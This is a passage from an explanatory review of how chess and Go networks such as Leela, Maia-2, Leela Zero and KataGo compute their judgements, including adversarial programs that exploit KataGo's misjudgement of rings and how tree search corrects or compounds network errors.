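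With enough search, the full program finds the rejected moves anyway. Sandmann and colleagues compared the ordinary program with a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13. Both used the full network's value output. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each version played the winning first move:

| Positions searched | Final policy | Layer-13 policy |
|---|---|---|
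| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the winning move has a low prior, the search takes longer to try it, but once it does, the value network usually rates the resulting position as winning. However, in most of the 49 forgotten puzzles where the training search missed the winning move, the value network rated the position after that move as losing.

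The comparison favours layer 13 because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final policy gets it wrong. On solved puzzles, which have the opposite bias, the layer-13 policy chose the right move 76.7% of the time without search and 98.6% of the time when it searched eight positions. Even a short search therefore makes up for most of what the final layer adds on those puzzles.

### A network that plays worse on request

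When Leela rejects the right move, it is making an error. Another chess network, Maia-2, plays bad moves by design, because it predicts what a human player of a given rating would do, including the player's mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether Maia-2 has less information about the position when set to a low rating or uses the same information differently.

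In each of 1.15 million collected positions, Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting, but at some higher setting it switches to the best move and chooses it at every setting above that. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The position and the network's weights stay the same, so only the rating setting can explain the change.

The researchers first trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a knight is pinned or a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

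Maia-2's design makes some of this stability unavoidable. A convolutional network first processes the board without the rating, and later layers add to its output rather than replacing it. The rating only affects the attention queries in two later transformer layers. Facts about the board that the convolutional network computes should therefore be easy to read at every rating setting, however the later layers use them.

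Jiao and colleagues then kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained its final output layer, which turns 1,024 activations into scores for moves. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions in which the best move deals with that concept and the low-rated move ignores it. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in new positions of the same kind:

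| Version | Ratings below 1200 | Ratings 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Concept's features strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| New output layer | 82.8% | 91.2% |

An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings, so the low-rated activations must contain much of the same usable information. The two middle rows come from a second experiment, which strengthened sparse features without retraining the output. Strengthening features linked to the concept helped much more than strengthening random ones, and changed average probe accuracy by less than one percentage point.

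Jiao and colleagues conclude that setting Maia-2 to a low rating mainly changes how it uses its knowledge, not how much it has. The results support this for simple facts about the current board. They are weaker evidence that Maia-2 had already found the best move at the low rating, because the new output layer was trained on the right answers. That layer may have learned to combine facts about the board into a choice that the original network had not made at that rating.

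Retraining the output layer did not uncover a generally stronger player. On positions selected for concepts other than the one it was trained on, a new layer did worse on average than the original network at every rating band above the lowest. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each layer restores the use of a particular piece of knowledge. But a layer trained on threats to one square might instead have learned a narrow habit, such as moving or defending the piece there.

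Jiao and colleagues point out that the 172 concepts also leave out anything that depends on later moves. A low rating could therefore weaken Maia-2's internal look-ahead, if it has any, without changing the probe results.

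## What do Go networks compute, and where does their judgement fail?

Go networks can misjudge a position because they compute something slightly different from the fact that decides the game. This error occurs earlier than the one in chess networks, which can play a bad move even when their activations contain the facts needed to avoid it. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the main experiments, and with search it is much stronger than any human player. A program that plays like a beginner can still beat it almost every time by setting up one rare type of position.

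### Liberties, ladders and living groups

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties (*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, 2026). The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it with one move.

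A ladder is a series of such threats. Suppose Black puts a white stone in atari. White adds a stone next to it, which gives the pair two liberties, and Black fills one of them, so White is in atari again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where Black captures all the chased stones. But if another white stone is already in the path, White connects to it and escapes. This stone, called a ladder breaker, may be on the far side of the board from the first threat.

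A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Suppose a black group surrounds two single empty points and White has filled all its outside liberties. White would have to fill both points to capture the group, but the rules forbid a stone on either one because it would have no liberties while Black still had the other. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) includes a proof that also covers larger eyes. A group with only one such point can be captured, because White's stone there fills its last liberty.

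### Where Leela Zero stores what it computes

Leela Zero, which is separate from the chess program Leela, is an open-source Go program that copies the design of AlphaGo Zero. Its largest network has 40 blocks of layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a 19-by-19 grid of activations, one for each point on the board. The network's only inputs are the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so it has to work out liberties and ladders itself.

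Many channels keep the same role through much of the network. Some hold the positions of one player's stones. Channel 166 resembles the policy output, and even in the first block it is active only on empty points. Applying the policy head to earlier blocks, as in the logit lens, also gives recognisable moves, but the output is close to the final policy only after about block 30.

Passing is a legal move in Go, but it doesn't correspond to any point on the board. Leela Zero stores information about passing along the board's top edge. The policy head reads two grids of move scores, and one of them is shifted down by a row, which leaves its top row free for this information. The head's weights also let scores in the third row from the bottom affect the pass probability. Rotating a Go board doesn't change the game, so all four rotations of a position should give the same pass probability. In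 an artificial position, the pass probability was two to three times as high in the rotation that put the likely moves in that row as in the other rotations. Researchers had predicted this error by reading the weights.

The value head reads a single grid with a checkerboard pattern, where activations raise the evaluation on some points and lower it on alternate points. It is still unclear how the network computes the evaluation or why it stores it this way.

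### One channel that affects the reading of ladders

Researchers tested how Leela Zero judges ladders on 50 pairs of boards, each pair identical except that one board had a ladder breaker. The policy network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. It can therefore judge at least some simple ladders without search.

Activation patching traced much of the difference to one channel. Copying channel 118 from the board with the breaker to the board without it, in the first five blocks only, produced 80% of the change in log probability, enough to lower a probability of 40% to about 6%. The patch replaces 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million activations that those five blocks output. Copying the next most important channel produced 16% of the change.

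The network also computes this about as early as its architecture allows. Each block contains two convolutions, so information moves at most two points per block in any direction. In one example, information needed at least four blocks to travel from the breaker to the ladder move, and channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards by the fifth block.

Channel 118 does not detect ladders, however. When the researchers moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed almost the same. The channel seems to register whether a stone stands in the ladder's path, so other parts of the network must detect the ladder itself.

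The explanation is also incomplete for the blocks before channel 118, where a set of 154 channels in specific blocks accounted for only about two fifths of its effect. The main result covers ladders in one diagonal direction, although similar channels exist for the other three. The network judged ladders much less well when they had already run a shorter or longer distance than those in the test.

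### What KataGo receives as input

Ordinary code works out ladders for KataGo's network and gives it the results as inputs (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). These inputs mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder and moves that would catch the opponent in one. Other inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties and areas that are safe however often the opponent moves there.

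To measure how much these inputs help, Wu trained a version without them and without two small rules about passing. After about two days, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the normal version and had used 1.55 times as much training as the normal version needed to reach the same strength. A network can therefore become strong without the inputs, but it learns more slowly.

Ladders are easy to calculate but hard for a network to learn. Ordinary code handles them easily because each side has only one sensible move at every step. They are hard for a network because the result can depend on a single stone far across an empty part of the board, and because strong players seldom play ladders out, so training games contain few examples of how long ones end. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders,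 although novices learn them early.

The inputs also make KataGo's search explore a ladder less when they show that it fails, even though players occasionally need to run such a ladder because its forcing moves help to capture something on the other side of the board.

### Breaking an evaluation into interactions

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied KataGo's value output without looking at its activations. They chose ten stones in a position, five of each colour. They removed every possible combination of these, keeping the other stones in place, and ran the network on all 1,024 resulting boards.

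They measured White's advantage v as the log-odds of a White win. The interaction among a set of stones S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is White's advantage when, of the ten stones, only those in T remain. |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in S and T. Suppose S has two stones, and v is 0 with neither, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, which is what the two stones add together beyond their separate effects.

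This kind of interaction applies only if every stone in the set is present. Zhou and colleagues added a second kind, which applies if at least one is present. Of the roughly 2,000 possible interactions, 80% to 85% had a negligible effect, and a revised method raised this share to over 90%. But 100 to 250 interactions typically remained for each position, even though they involved only ten of its stones.

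Most of the interactions the original method found involved many stones, which makes them hard to explain and unlikely to apply to other positions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to unbalanced boards. Real games have about equal numbers of black and white stones, but removing stones can leave one side with many more. White's advantage then levels off instead of growing with each extra stone.

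This can create an interaction among unrelated stones. Suppose three unrelated white stones should each add 1 to the advantage, but the network's output stops rising at 2. The formula then gives an interaction of 2 − (3 × 2) + (3 × 1) − 0 = −1. The revised method corrects for the imbalance, and a further version penalises interactions among many stones. Some of the simplicity of the results therefore comes from the method rather than the network.

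Some interactions among many stones probably reflect Go itself. A chain of eight stones can break if any one is missing, so its safety may depend on all eight. The professional players who worked on the study could explain some patterns, such as a white stone that lowered White's score because it wasted a move. They could not explain why one set of three stones favoured White by 1.00 while another, which shared two of those stones, favoured Black by 1.15.

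### A weak program that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for KataGo's weaknesses by training a program to beat it. This adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but by playing KataGo instead of itself. Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, although the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

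The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass. They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
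| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

(KataGo used the passing rule in the first two rows. The adversary ran 600 simulations per move throughout.)

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 simulations it is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary ranked as a novice on a public Go server and lost to one of the paper's authors, also a novice. It beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a particular mistake.

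In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changes its evaluation only one ply before the adversary captures the ring. In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed in most detail, until ply 189 KataGo could have saved its ring with a move trivial for a strong human player.

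A human can learn the adversary's method, so it is not just a memorised sequence of moves that happens to beat KataGo. A co-author who is a Go expert learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

More search makes the mistake less common but does not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. Each was the last position in its game where KataGo could still have won. With a billion simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

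### Changes that should not matter

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself misleads the network by comparing nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. They broke the ring by swapping the colours of one or two stones, or by moving a stone one point. In a position they composed, breaking the ring did not change the score, the liberty counts, the best moves or the fate of any group, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently.

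The researchers then compared the network's activations on the two boards. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels changed when KataGo trained on positions with rings. Moving a stone in a control position whose ring was already broken did not produce the board-wide difference, so the channels seem to respond to the ring rather than to any small change.

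This doesn't show that these channels cause the mistake, because Wang and colleagues did not patch them to see whether the evaluation improved. Other differences between the original and retrained networks became pronounced around layers 21 and 22, so the error may begin before layer 26.

### How might the network count liberties?

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu suggested that KataGo's convolutional network counts liberties by passing totals between neighbouring stones. At each stone, the network could add that stone's liberties to the total from one side and pass the result to the next stone. This works for a row of stones because the count stops at the end of the row.

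In a ring, the count has no end point, so it can include the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has four liberties. After 20 steps, the count returns to its starting stone with a total of four, and after four laps the total is 16. The main network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, which gives it 80 steps, enough for four laps. The ring would then seem much safer than it is.

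KataGo's liberty inputs may not prevent this because they mark only stones with three liberties or fewer, and by the time the ring is down to three, it is often too late to save the game. Wang and colleagues examined 25 adversary wins at each of two levels of search. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 plies before the capture in one set and 8.4 in the other.

Wu's main evidence is that breaking the ring usually corrects the evaluation, even when the group inside remains surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another independently trained program also badly misjudged rings. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so training would barely penalise a counting rule that fails on them. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common and cause no trouble. Wu was more than 70% confident that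 the explanation was broadly right.

Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network might also count eyes this way. If the network counted one eye twice, the group would seem to have two eyes and therefore to be completely safe. This fits KataGo's extreme confidence better than an error about liberties alone, because a group with many liberties can still die.

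Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Earlier in its training, the adversary beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were usually not rings. In one later game, KataGo misjudged a ring that was still missing a stone. The network may rely on several rules of thumb that work for common shapes, rather than one counting procedure.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether convolution caused this vulnerability by training a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points in a single layer. An adversary retrained against this program won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 simulations per move. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer program used 512 simulations per move.

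So passing information between neighbours cannot be the only cause, although a transformer might still learn a counting rule with the same flaw. The programs were also all trained by self-play, which seldom produces large rings. This supports the part of Wu's explanation about rare training examples more than the part about convolution. Nobody has yet found the counting rule inside a network, so it remains a hypothesis.

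### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won only 6% of games against KataGo without search and none against KataGo with search. But each time researchers retrained the adversary, it found other rings that KataGo misjudged.

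Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. One was the transformer. The other was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The table shows how well the retrained adversaries did:

| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
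| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.)

The table doesn't rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine rounds when it used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

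All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, but the rings differed in size, location and contents. To human players, these differences are minor and hardly affect how to defend. The networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on, but did not reliably handle new ones.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. An adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, which used 512 simulations, by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture one stone in return, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, made the capture illegal. The same arrangement is usually harmless in ordinary games, and changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions. The network had probably learned the usual result for the shape without learning when the rule changes it.

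These tests don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026, because the newest network they include dates from May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, from December 2025, still cites the attacks as an example of a top program's weaknesses, but doesn't test newer networks. A fair test would need a newly trained adversary, since KataGo had learned to beat old adversaries but remained vulnerable to new ones.

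### When a rule and a concept come apart

On positions from ordinary games, a count that fails on large rings gives nearly the same answers as a correct one, so researchers can hardly tell the two apart from a probe's score. They need positions where the concept and a likely substitute give different answers, and training an adversary is one way to find such positions.

Such failures show that the network is not using the exact concept, but they don't show what it uses instead. KataGo may count a ring's liberties or eyes several times, or it may have learned that ring-shaped groups usually survive. Researchers could compare these explanations by adding liberties one at a time to a ring that remains doomed. The network's confidence that the ring will survive should rise with each added liberty if it counts liberties repeatedly, but should start high and change little if it has only learned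 that rings usually survive.

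## How does search change the network's judgement?

In most positions, search corrects the network's mistakes and makes the program much stronger, but some of KataGo's mistakes about rings remain after a billion simulations. A search begins with the policy network's preferences and relies more on the value network's evaluations as it examines more positions. It can still choose a bad move if those evaluations are wrong in the same way throughout the tree. Its choice is also harder to explain than the network's, because hundreds or thousands of evaluations contribute to it.

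### How much strength search adds

Silver and colleagues measured the effect of search on the final version of AlphaGo Zero. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. The 2,130-point gap means the network should score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the figure depends on games against programs of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network was 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the complete program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015.

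For the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Each version had five seconds per move on the same machine:

| Source of priors | Evaluation of positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Simple patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
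| Simple patterns | Value network | 1,655 |
| Simple patterns | Rollouts | 1,457 |
| Policy network, no search | None | 1,517 |

Search added 1,373 points to the policy network's rating. But a search without either network was weaker than the policy network without search, which won 78% of the games between them. Removing the policy network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474). These losses add up to more than the full program's lead over any version in the table, so they can't be separate contributions, and each component adds more when the others are present.

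A better network also improves a program that already searches a lot. Monroe and colleagues compared two versions of Leela, one with its Chessformer network, Leela-CF, and one with an older convolutional network of about the same size. Both versions had equal time, enough for the older one to run roughly 160,000 simulations over a game. In 2,000 games, the new version won 846, drew 931 and lost 223, a gain of 112 Elo points. With four times as much time, the gain was 105 points.

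When both networks chose moves by policy alone, without search, the new one was 278 points stronger than the old one. The gap was smaller with search, so search seems to make up for part of a weaker network's disadvantage. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the tournaments used different opponents and openings, and frequent draws compress the rating scale.

A gain of over 100 points is still large for a top engine. Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition for chess programs. In one of these, a knockout cup with 32 engines, Leela beat Stockfish in the final.

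### How long a good move can wait

The prior affects how soon the search examines a move. Suppose that the exploration constant c is 1, the policy network's favourite has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.3, and the search has spent all N visits so far on it. Under the selection rule, the favourite's total is

0.3 + 0.6 · √N / (1 + N)

Another move has a prior of P and no visits. AlphaGo Zero gives every untried move a starting value of 0, so this move's total is

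0 + P · √N

The search first tries the move when its total overtakes the favourite's:

| Prior of the untried move | Visits to the favourite | Favourite's total | Untried move's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.434 | 0.424 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.431 | 0.436 |
| 0.01 | 1,016 | 0.31881 | 0.31875 |
| 0.01 | 1,017 | 0.31880 | 0.31890 |

The untried move gets its first visit after 19 visits to the favourite if its prior is 0.1, and after 1,017 if its prior is 0.01. The favourite's bonus becomes small after many visits, so search then tries the other move only when P · √N exceeds about 0.3, or N exceeds (0.3 / P)². Halving a small prior therefore makes the delay about four times as long. The delay also grows with the favourite's value. If that value were 0.6, the move with a prior of 0.01 would get its first visit after about 3,700 visits to the favourite.

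Untried moves start with a value of 0, which represents an even game, so they look worse than the favourite when the player is ahead and better when the player is behind. If the favourite's value were −0.3, the search would try even the move with a prior of 0.01 after visiting the favourite once.

AlphaZero's training searches had only 800 simulations, too few to reach the neglected move in the first example. If the search never tries a move, it also can't teach the policy network that the move is good. To reduce this problem, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play:

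P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η

Here p is the policy network's probability for the move and η is the move's share of the noise. Most of the noise usually falls on a few moves. If a move with a probability of 0.01 receives a fifth of the noise and the favourite receives none, the move's prior rises to about 0.06. The search then tries it after about 40 visits. The noise applies only at the root, so the search can still miss an important reply deeper in the tree.

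### Why a stronger player can be a worse guide

AlphaGo played better with priors from the policy network trained only to predict human moves than with priors from the stronger network, which had trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best move.

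Giving the second choice a tiny probability doesn't hurt a player without search, because it never plays that move. But a search may need the second choice when the first turns out to be bad. If the stronger network gives the right move a prior of 0.01 and the weaker one gives it 0.1, the search in the example above takes more than 50 times as long to try that move with the stronger network's prior as with the weaker one's.

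This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to flatten the stronger network's probabilities without changing its ranking of the moves, and see whether it then guided the search better. The weaker network was better only for providing priors, but AlphaGo did better with a value network trained on the stronger policy's games when evaluating positions.

Speed matters too, because a slow network leaves time for fewer simulations. Silver and colleagues tested policy networks of several sizes against the one AlphaGo used in its matches. The last network in the table averages its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board:

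| Policy network | Human moves predicted | Time per position | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match version | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Smaller | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| Larger | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| Larger, averaged | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

(A network that is equal to the match version wins 50%.)

The most accurate network won 69% of its games without search but only 5% with it. The smallest network lost most of its games without search and won slightly more than half with it. A tournament without search is therefore a poor way to choose a network for a program that searches under a time limit.

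### From the prior towards the values

The worked example covers only the first visit to a move. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe how the search divides its visits overall. They show that the visit shares approximately solve an optimisation problem. Let y(a) be the share of visits that move a receives, with all the shares adding up to one. The search approximately maximises

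Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the average value of the moves, weighted by their shares. It would be highest if the best-scoring move received every visit. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows as they move apart. It becomes infinite if a move with a positive prior gets no share at all, so the best solution always leaves something for every move. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums:

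λ = c · √N / (N + number of legal moves)

In a long search, λ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the priors matter a great deal at first and less as the search continues.

The exact solution is

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose a position has only two legal moves. The policy network strongly prefers one, with a prior of 0.9, but its value is only 0.1. The other has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.3. If c is 1 and the values don't change during the search, the solution is:

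| Simulations | λ | Share of the policy's favourite | Share of the better-scoring move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 41% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 14% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4% | 96% |

After ten simulations, the search still mostly agrees with the policy network. By 100, it prefers the other move.

AlphaZero's programmers did not design the selection rule to solve this problem. But Grill and colleagues prove that the rule always picks a move whose current share of visits is no higher than its share in the exact solution (counting one extra visit for every move). If the exact solution stayed fixed, then after 800 simulations in a position with 35 legal moves, no move's share would differ from its exact share by more than about four percentage points.

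The approximation is worse in short searches. Visit counts are whole numbers, so five simulations can't produce a share of 3%. The search may also need many more simulations after it finds a very good move before the visit count reflects this. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the change helped a lot with five simulations per step and only slightly with 50. They didn't test it in chess or Go, but they expect it to help there because the search works in the same way.

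The formula takes each move's value Q(a) as given and describes how the search weighs it against the move's prior. That value depends on what the search finds below the move.

### Tests against perfect play

Endgames with known solutions show how often search corrects a network and how often it fails. In their tablebase tests of Leela, Haque and colleagues included a weak network from very early in training as well as the strong one. These are the mistakes each made in the four-piece endgames, with the share of positions in brackets:

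| Network | Alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network without search made far fewer mistakes than the weak network with search. Search cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of 67 and the weak network's by a factor of 12. Better evaluations give the search better evidence for changing the policy network's choice.

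In one example position, White can win by moving the queen to g1 but only draw by moving it to a1. The policy network gives the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% compared with 9.7% for the winning move. But the value network rates the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, so the search switches to the winning move within a few simulations.

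Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the tests to a sample of five-piece endgames in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. Across all their endgames, Leela's policy network chose a wrong move in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, the network failed to keep the win in 1.14% of winning positions. In about half of these failures, White could have attacked or captured a pawn that was already under threat. People rarely miss such a capture. Sadmine and colleagues then repeated four of the four-piece tests with a search of up to 400 positions, and Leela made far fewer mistakes.

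Go has no tablebases for the full board, but some endgames split into separate areas that don't affect each other. An exact solver can analyse each area and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested the same problems with the areas more clearly separated, and two sets of mostly easier positions. The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs:

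| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 simulations | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect play | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simplified positions | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of simulations ten times, up to 102,400. The weak network's success rate on the difficult problems kept rising, to about 60%. The strong network's success rate rose at first, then fell. Each difficult set has only 22 problems, so one problem changes the score by 4.5 percentage points, and part of the fall could be chance. Husna and Müller suspect that some of the correct choices were luck.

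Longer searches don't always lead to a winning move, as two problems show. In one, a single move wins, and KataGo never settled on it. The policy network's favourite was a losing move, and search gradually replaced it with another losing move that had started with a low prior. After 25,600 simulations, that second move was receiving almost every new visit. In the other problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one in a longer search. It gave the losing moves high winning chances throughout.

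With accurate evaluations, the estimated chance of winning should approach 100% for winning moves and 0% for losing ones. In these problems, the estimates for the two kinds of move stayed close together, so more simulations did little to help the search pick the right one. Winning and losing differ by only half a point, and the difference may not become clear until the end of a long sequence. The solver can handle such problems with solutions of more than 60 plies.

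KataGo's training may also give it little practice at such fine distinctions. In 345 of the simplified positions, the solver could identify the move that improved the position most. KataGo's strong policy network chose a winning move in all 345, but it chose that move in only 72.8%. A program can win an easy game without always playing the most valuable move, but missing that move can lose a game decided by half a point.

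Even so, KataGo usually kept the win when it played complete games against the solver with 500 simulations per move. It won 90.8% of the games that started from positions taken from perfect play, and every game that started from a simplified position.

### Why understanding the network does not explain the program

Even if researchers could fully explain the network's output for any position, they would still need to explain how the search combines the network's outputs for hundreds or thousands of positions into one move.

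MCTS averages these outputs, so what matters is how their errors combine. If each of n evaluations has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each evaluation has a typical error of 0.2 and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of 800 evaluations has a typical error of only 0.007. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average has a typical error of 0.1, and even a million evaluations would hardly reduce it. Errors about a ring in Go or a fortress in chess are strongly correlated because the same feature appears in nearly every position the search reaches. Knowing what the network computes for one position isn't enough to tell whether its error will cancel out in the tree.

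In practice, the search returns to moves that have scored well rather than choosing positions at random, so it spends more time on positions that the network overrates. A single evaluation can also change where the search goes next. In the earlier example, the untried move with a prior of 0.1 gets its first visit after 19 visits to the favourite. If the value network rates the new position at 0.4, the move's total rises to 0.62, well above the favourite's 0.43, and the search returns to it at once. If the rating is −0.2, the search doesn't return until it has made about 120 visits in total. By then, evaluations of many other positions have affected its choices.

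Search recovers almost all the winning moves that Leela's last layer rejects, but it doesn't remove KataGo's error about rings. It is therefore hard to predict whether a finding about the network will hold for the full program, and researchers have to test each case with the search running.

Search also influences the policy network through training. The network learned from earlier searches, so those searches partly explain which moves it prefers. Its weights retain the effect of those searches but not the lines that produced it.

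### Following evaluations through a tree

Researchers have done little to explain the search itself. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, found only a few approaches, mostly for single-player games. They point out that the tree holds relatively little information that is easy to put into words.

Their own program, which doesn't use neural networks, writes short explanations from the tree's statistics and was built to work with over 1,400 games. In some cases, the search has proved a result, and the explanation is clear, such as that a move wins in two turns whatever the opponent does. In others, the statistics are misleading. In a position from Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, the program described 89 of 221 legal moves as highly likely wins, but estimated a winning chance of only 55% for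 the move it chose. One rejected move had an estimated chance of 100%. Some of the 89 had probably won one or two random simulations by luck. The explanation attributed the choice to a second statistic, a move's average result whenever it appears in a simulation. That statistic did influence the search, but a reader could easily conclude that the program had rejected dozens of winning moves.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to answer questions about recorded searches. The system classifies the user's question, extends the relevant part of the search if the tree doesn't contain enough evidence, and then writes an answer from visit counts, values and estimates of risk. This could explain why the program rejected a move, for example by citing a strong reply, but it would not explain why a value network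 rated the position after that reply as lost.

MuZero's search runs on internal states that a network predicts, not on real board positions. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn these states back into boards. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku, the boards were accurate a few plies ahead but blurred after 20. The program still played well, and they conclude that search compensates for the errors, although very large trees made it play worse. Their method shows which positions the search was examining, but not how the network evaluated them. AlphaZero and Leela avoid these prediction errors because their searches apply the real rules.

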